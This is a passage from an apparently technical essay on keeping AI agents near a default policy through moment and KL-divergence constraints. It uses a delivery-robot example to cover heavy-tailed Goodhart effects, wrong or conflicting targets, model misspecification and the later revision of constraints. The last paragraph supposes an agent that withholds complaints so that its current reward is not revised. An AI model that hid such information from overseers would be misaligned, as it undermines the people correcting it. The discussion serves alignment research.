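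Keeping an agent close to its default behaviour can preserve the faults in that behaviour. If the courier blocks a cycle lane on 30% of its trips, whichever route it takes, it will still do so on 30% of trips after the designer sets the mean. A constraint can also make a fault more common. Women are the subject of 7.4% of GPT-2's biographies. If half of those dwelt on the women's looks, such texts would make up 3.7% of all its biographies. Raising the share of women to 50% would raise the share of such texts to 25%, because minimum-KL selection keeps the proportions within each group.

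A simple default may at least be harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe, but a very capable agent that maximises a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe. The designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to prevent this by improving the objective. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. These conditions would not cover a highly capable default.

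### Rare extremes

Pinsker's inequality gives no finite bound when R is infinite. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the result extends to some unbounded quantities whose extremes are rare enough, such as those that follow a bell curve. The result fails for heavy-tailed quantities, where the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

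Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the default distribution, other distributions can have an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the default. Their construction raises the probability of exceeding a threshold t to c/t. Outcomes above t then contribute at least c to the mean, so the mean rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly (c/t) ln(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. With c fixed, this approaches zero as t grows if the quantity is heavy-tailed.

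Suppose a delivery causes more than €t of damage with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1. Average damage is then €2. These changes all raise the average by about €20:

| Damage above | Default chance | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
| €10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 |
| €1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

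An agent that only keeps its divergence within a budget could therefore cause far more damage on average while hardly departing from its default. Exact minimum-KL selection on delivery time is safer. It multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that depends only on the route, and the courier's largest factor is 0.554/0.333, or about 1.66. The average of any omitted nonnegative quantity therefore rises by at most 66%, however heavy its tail, so average damage here could not exceed €3.32.

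This protection disappears if the constrained feature is heavy-tailed and the target is above its default mean. No policy is then closest to the default, because a policy can always meet the target with less divergence by relying on a rarer and more extreme event. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about an objective that, much like a target, stops rewarding a higher average once the average is high enough. Near-optimal policies for that objective diverge very little from the default, and their true value is no better than the default's.

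They also model a satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes whose measured reward, the true value plus an independent error, is above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true value a lighter one, raising the threshold eventually brings no improvement, because nearly all the highest scores come from large errors. If large errors are rare enough and true value has no upper limit, true value keeps rising with the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure too hard is useless or harmful.

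To see which case applies to language models, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, including those one reward model gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text in 1% of cases would be 13.35 nats from the chat model but gain only about 0.03 in average reward. They did not search all possible texts, and light tails guarantee good results only if the error is independent of true value, which they think is false in practice.

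A designer can remove the heavy tail by capping the feature. Suppose an agent must earn €1,000 on average for each client. Giving each client a 1-in-1,000 chance of €1 million meets the target but leaves 999 clients in 1,000 with nothing. If the feature counts at most €2,000 per client, and no client can lose money, at least half of the clients have to earn something. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can also be a mistake. A trading agent whose gains and losses are capped has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both exceed the cap.

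### Wrong targets

Even when the designer has the right features, the number may be wrong. Under minimum-KL selection, a small error in one target changes the average of another feature g at the rate

Cov(g, φ)/Var(φ)

where φ is the constrained feature and both quantities come from the chosen policy. For the courier, the variance of delivery time is 54.8 square minutes, and its covariance with taking the long route is 2.16. Each extra minute in the target should therefore add about 3.9 percentage points to the share of long trips. Changing the target from 16 to 17 actually adds 4.1. A designer can use the same formula with the default's records to see which features a new constraint would disturb most, but only for features that the records contain.

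With several constraints, the covariance matrix replaces the variance, and the change in the multipliers is approximately its inverse times the errors in the targets. Errors matter most when two features nearly duplicate each other. Suppose two features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the designer mistakenly sets one target to 0.1 and the other to −0.1. If the features are independent, the policy moves 0.01 nats from the default. If their correlation is 0.99, the policy moves 1 nat and the multipliers are 100 times as large, because the agent has to seek out the rare cases where the features diverge.

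The courier's multiplier has no finite value for a mean of exactly 10 minutes, and it is already large in magnitude for means slightly above 10. It is −0.064 per minute for a mean of 16, −0.24 for 11, −0.46 for 10.1 and −0.69 for 10.01. Almost impossible targets therefore make the agent give much more weight to small differences in the feature, including measurement errors.

### Constraints that conflict

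Suppose the earlier tolls apply (€3 for the short route, €1 for the others), and the designer asks for a mean travel time of at most 14 minutes and a mean cost of at most €1.50. The time limit requires taking the short route on at least 60% of trips, but the budget allows it on at most 25%, so no policy satisfies both constraints.

The agent could report the conflict, as it could when a route closes, or it could violate the constraints as little as possible. The result of the second option depends on the units. If the agent minimises the sum of the squared violations in minutes and euros, it uses the short route 59% of the time, with a mean of 14.1 minutes and a cost of €2.17. If it measures the cost in cents instead, it uses the short route 25% of the time, with a mean of 17.5 minutes and a cost of €1.50. To avoid an arbitrary answer, the designer has to specify how many cents a minute is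 worth or which limit has priority.

### A wrong model of the world

The agent may also be mistaken about the consequences of its actions. If the short route really takes 12 minutes instead of 10, the courier's mean is 17.1 minutes. A robust agent plans for every duration it considers possible. If it requires a mean of at most 16 even when the short route takes 12 minutes, its mix becomes about (0.62, 0.28, 0.10), and its mean is between 14.8 and 16, depending on the actual duration. An exact target for the mean can't be made robust in this way, because the mean of any policy that uses the short route depends on the unknown duration, and any policy that avoids the route averages at least 20 minutes.

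Such errors are more likely to do harm when an agent chooses plans by its own estimates. An agent that looks for plans with an estimated mean time below 16 will tend to pick those whose times it has underestimated. Accepting the first adequate plan doesn't remove this bias. According to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), an agent that accepts adequate options will still be disappointed more often than pleasantly surprised.

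Rahimian and Mehrotra study problems where the decision affects the uncertain quantities, as when a price affects demand. Their robust method guards against the worst distribution whose moments lie within given ranges, and those ranges depend on the decision. In a pricing and stocking problem, this reduced the disappointment after the decision by up to 65% on average compared with fixed ranges, but the medium and large versions took 2 to 25 times as long to solve.

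A designer may trust some parts of a model more than others. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) proposes a criterion for statisticians in this position: the worst expected loss over all distributions that satisfy the trusted moment constraints, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model. The courier could do the same if it trusted its records of average traffic but not the exact distribution of delays.

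### Making up for bad days

If the target applies to a running average, past results affect what the agent does next. Suppose roadworks slowed the first 50 of 100 deliveries to a mean of 20 minutes. To average 16 minutes over all 100, the robot must average 12 on the rest. With a uniform default, it now sends 83% of parcels past the school instead of 55%. Good past results can have the opposite effect. After a safe month, a robot with a limit on its average number of near misses could be careless for a week and still meet the limit.

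A policy that gives each new delivery an expected time of 16 minutes avoids both problems, but it may miss the average for the batch. The designer has to decide whether late parcels last week are a reason to hurry this week.

Stricter requirements on individual deliveries prevent such compensation, but they take the courier further from its default:

| Requirement | Short, middle and long routes | KL divergence |
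|---|---|---|
| Mean of 16 minutes | 0.554, 0.292, 0.154 | 0.124 |
| Mean of 16, at most 10% by the long route | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.155 |
| Mean of 16, none by the long route | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.426 |
| Every delivery within 16 minutes | 1, 0, 0 | 1.099 |

Under the last requirement, every parcel goes past the school. If breakdowns can happen on any route, no policy can guarantee meeting it. A limit on the probability of lateness is still possible, but it does not limit how late the late parcels are.

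### Revising the constraints

A designer who can't foresee every omission can correct the constraints later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the person reviews the world at regular intervals and may change the proxy or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because before the first review the robot could destroy a large amount of an attribute the proxy leaves out to raise the proxy slightly. The safest choice is then to switch the robot off immediately.

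The result improves if everything the robot takes from ignored attributes goes into those in the proxy. In that case, the person should name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of cost. In Neth's example, someone with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty gains four times as much from spending a little more on happiness. A robot told to raise happiness initially increases total utility from 6 to 6.64, when both attributes equal 3.32. If nobody intervenes, utility then falls to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round improves the result if the robot changes the world slowly enough between reviews. If the robot also holds the ignored attributes constant, and the person always names the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best possible state, given some conditions on the shape of utility and cost.

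Neth points out that the person would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, but people use proxies because they can't do this. He also considers the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse. This requires the person to notice the decline, which may come late, and to know whether the agent caused it.

Moment constraints suit gradual revision because a small change in a target produces a small change in behaviour. The courier's designer could lower the target mean from 20 minutes one minute at a time. By Pinsker's inequality, the first step changes the share of trips with any given property by at most about 6 percentage points, and the share of trips past the school rises by 5 points. Complaints from the school might then arrive before the target reaches 16, but a one-in-a-million accident probably would not happen by then.

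In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this process to contracts whose parties plan to renegotiate once they know more. They warn that an advanced agent that expects a revision may withhold information to keep its current reward. An agent given targets may still have this incentive. If the courier has to average 16 minutes this month and expects that complaints from the school would get the short route closed, it has a reason not to pass them on.
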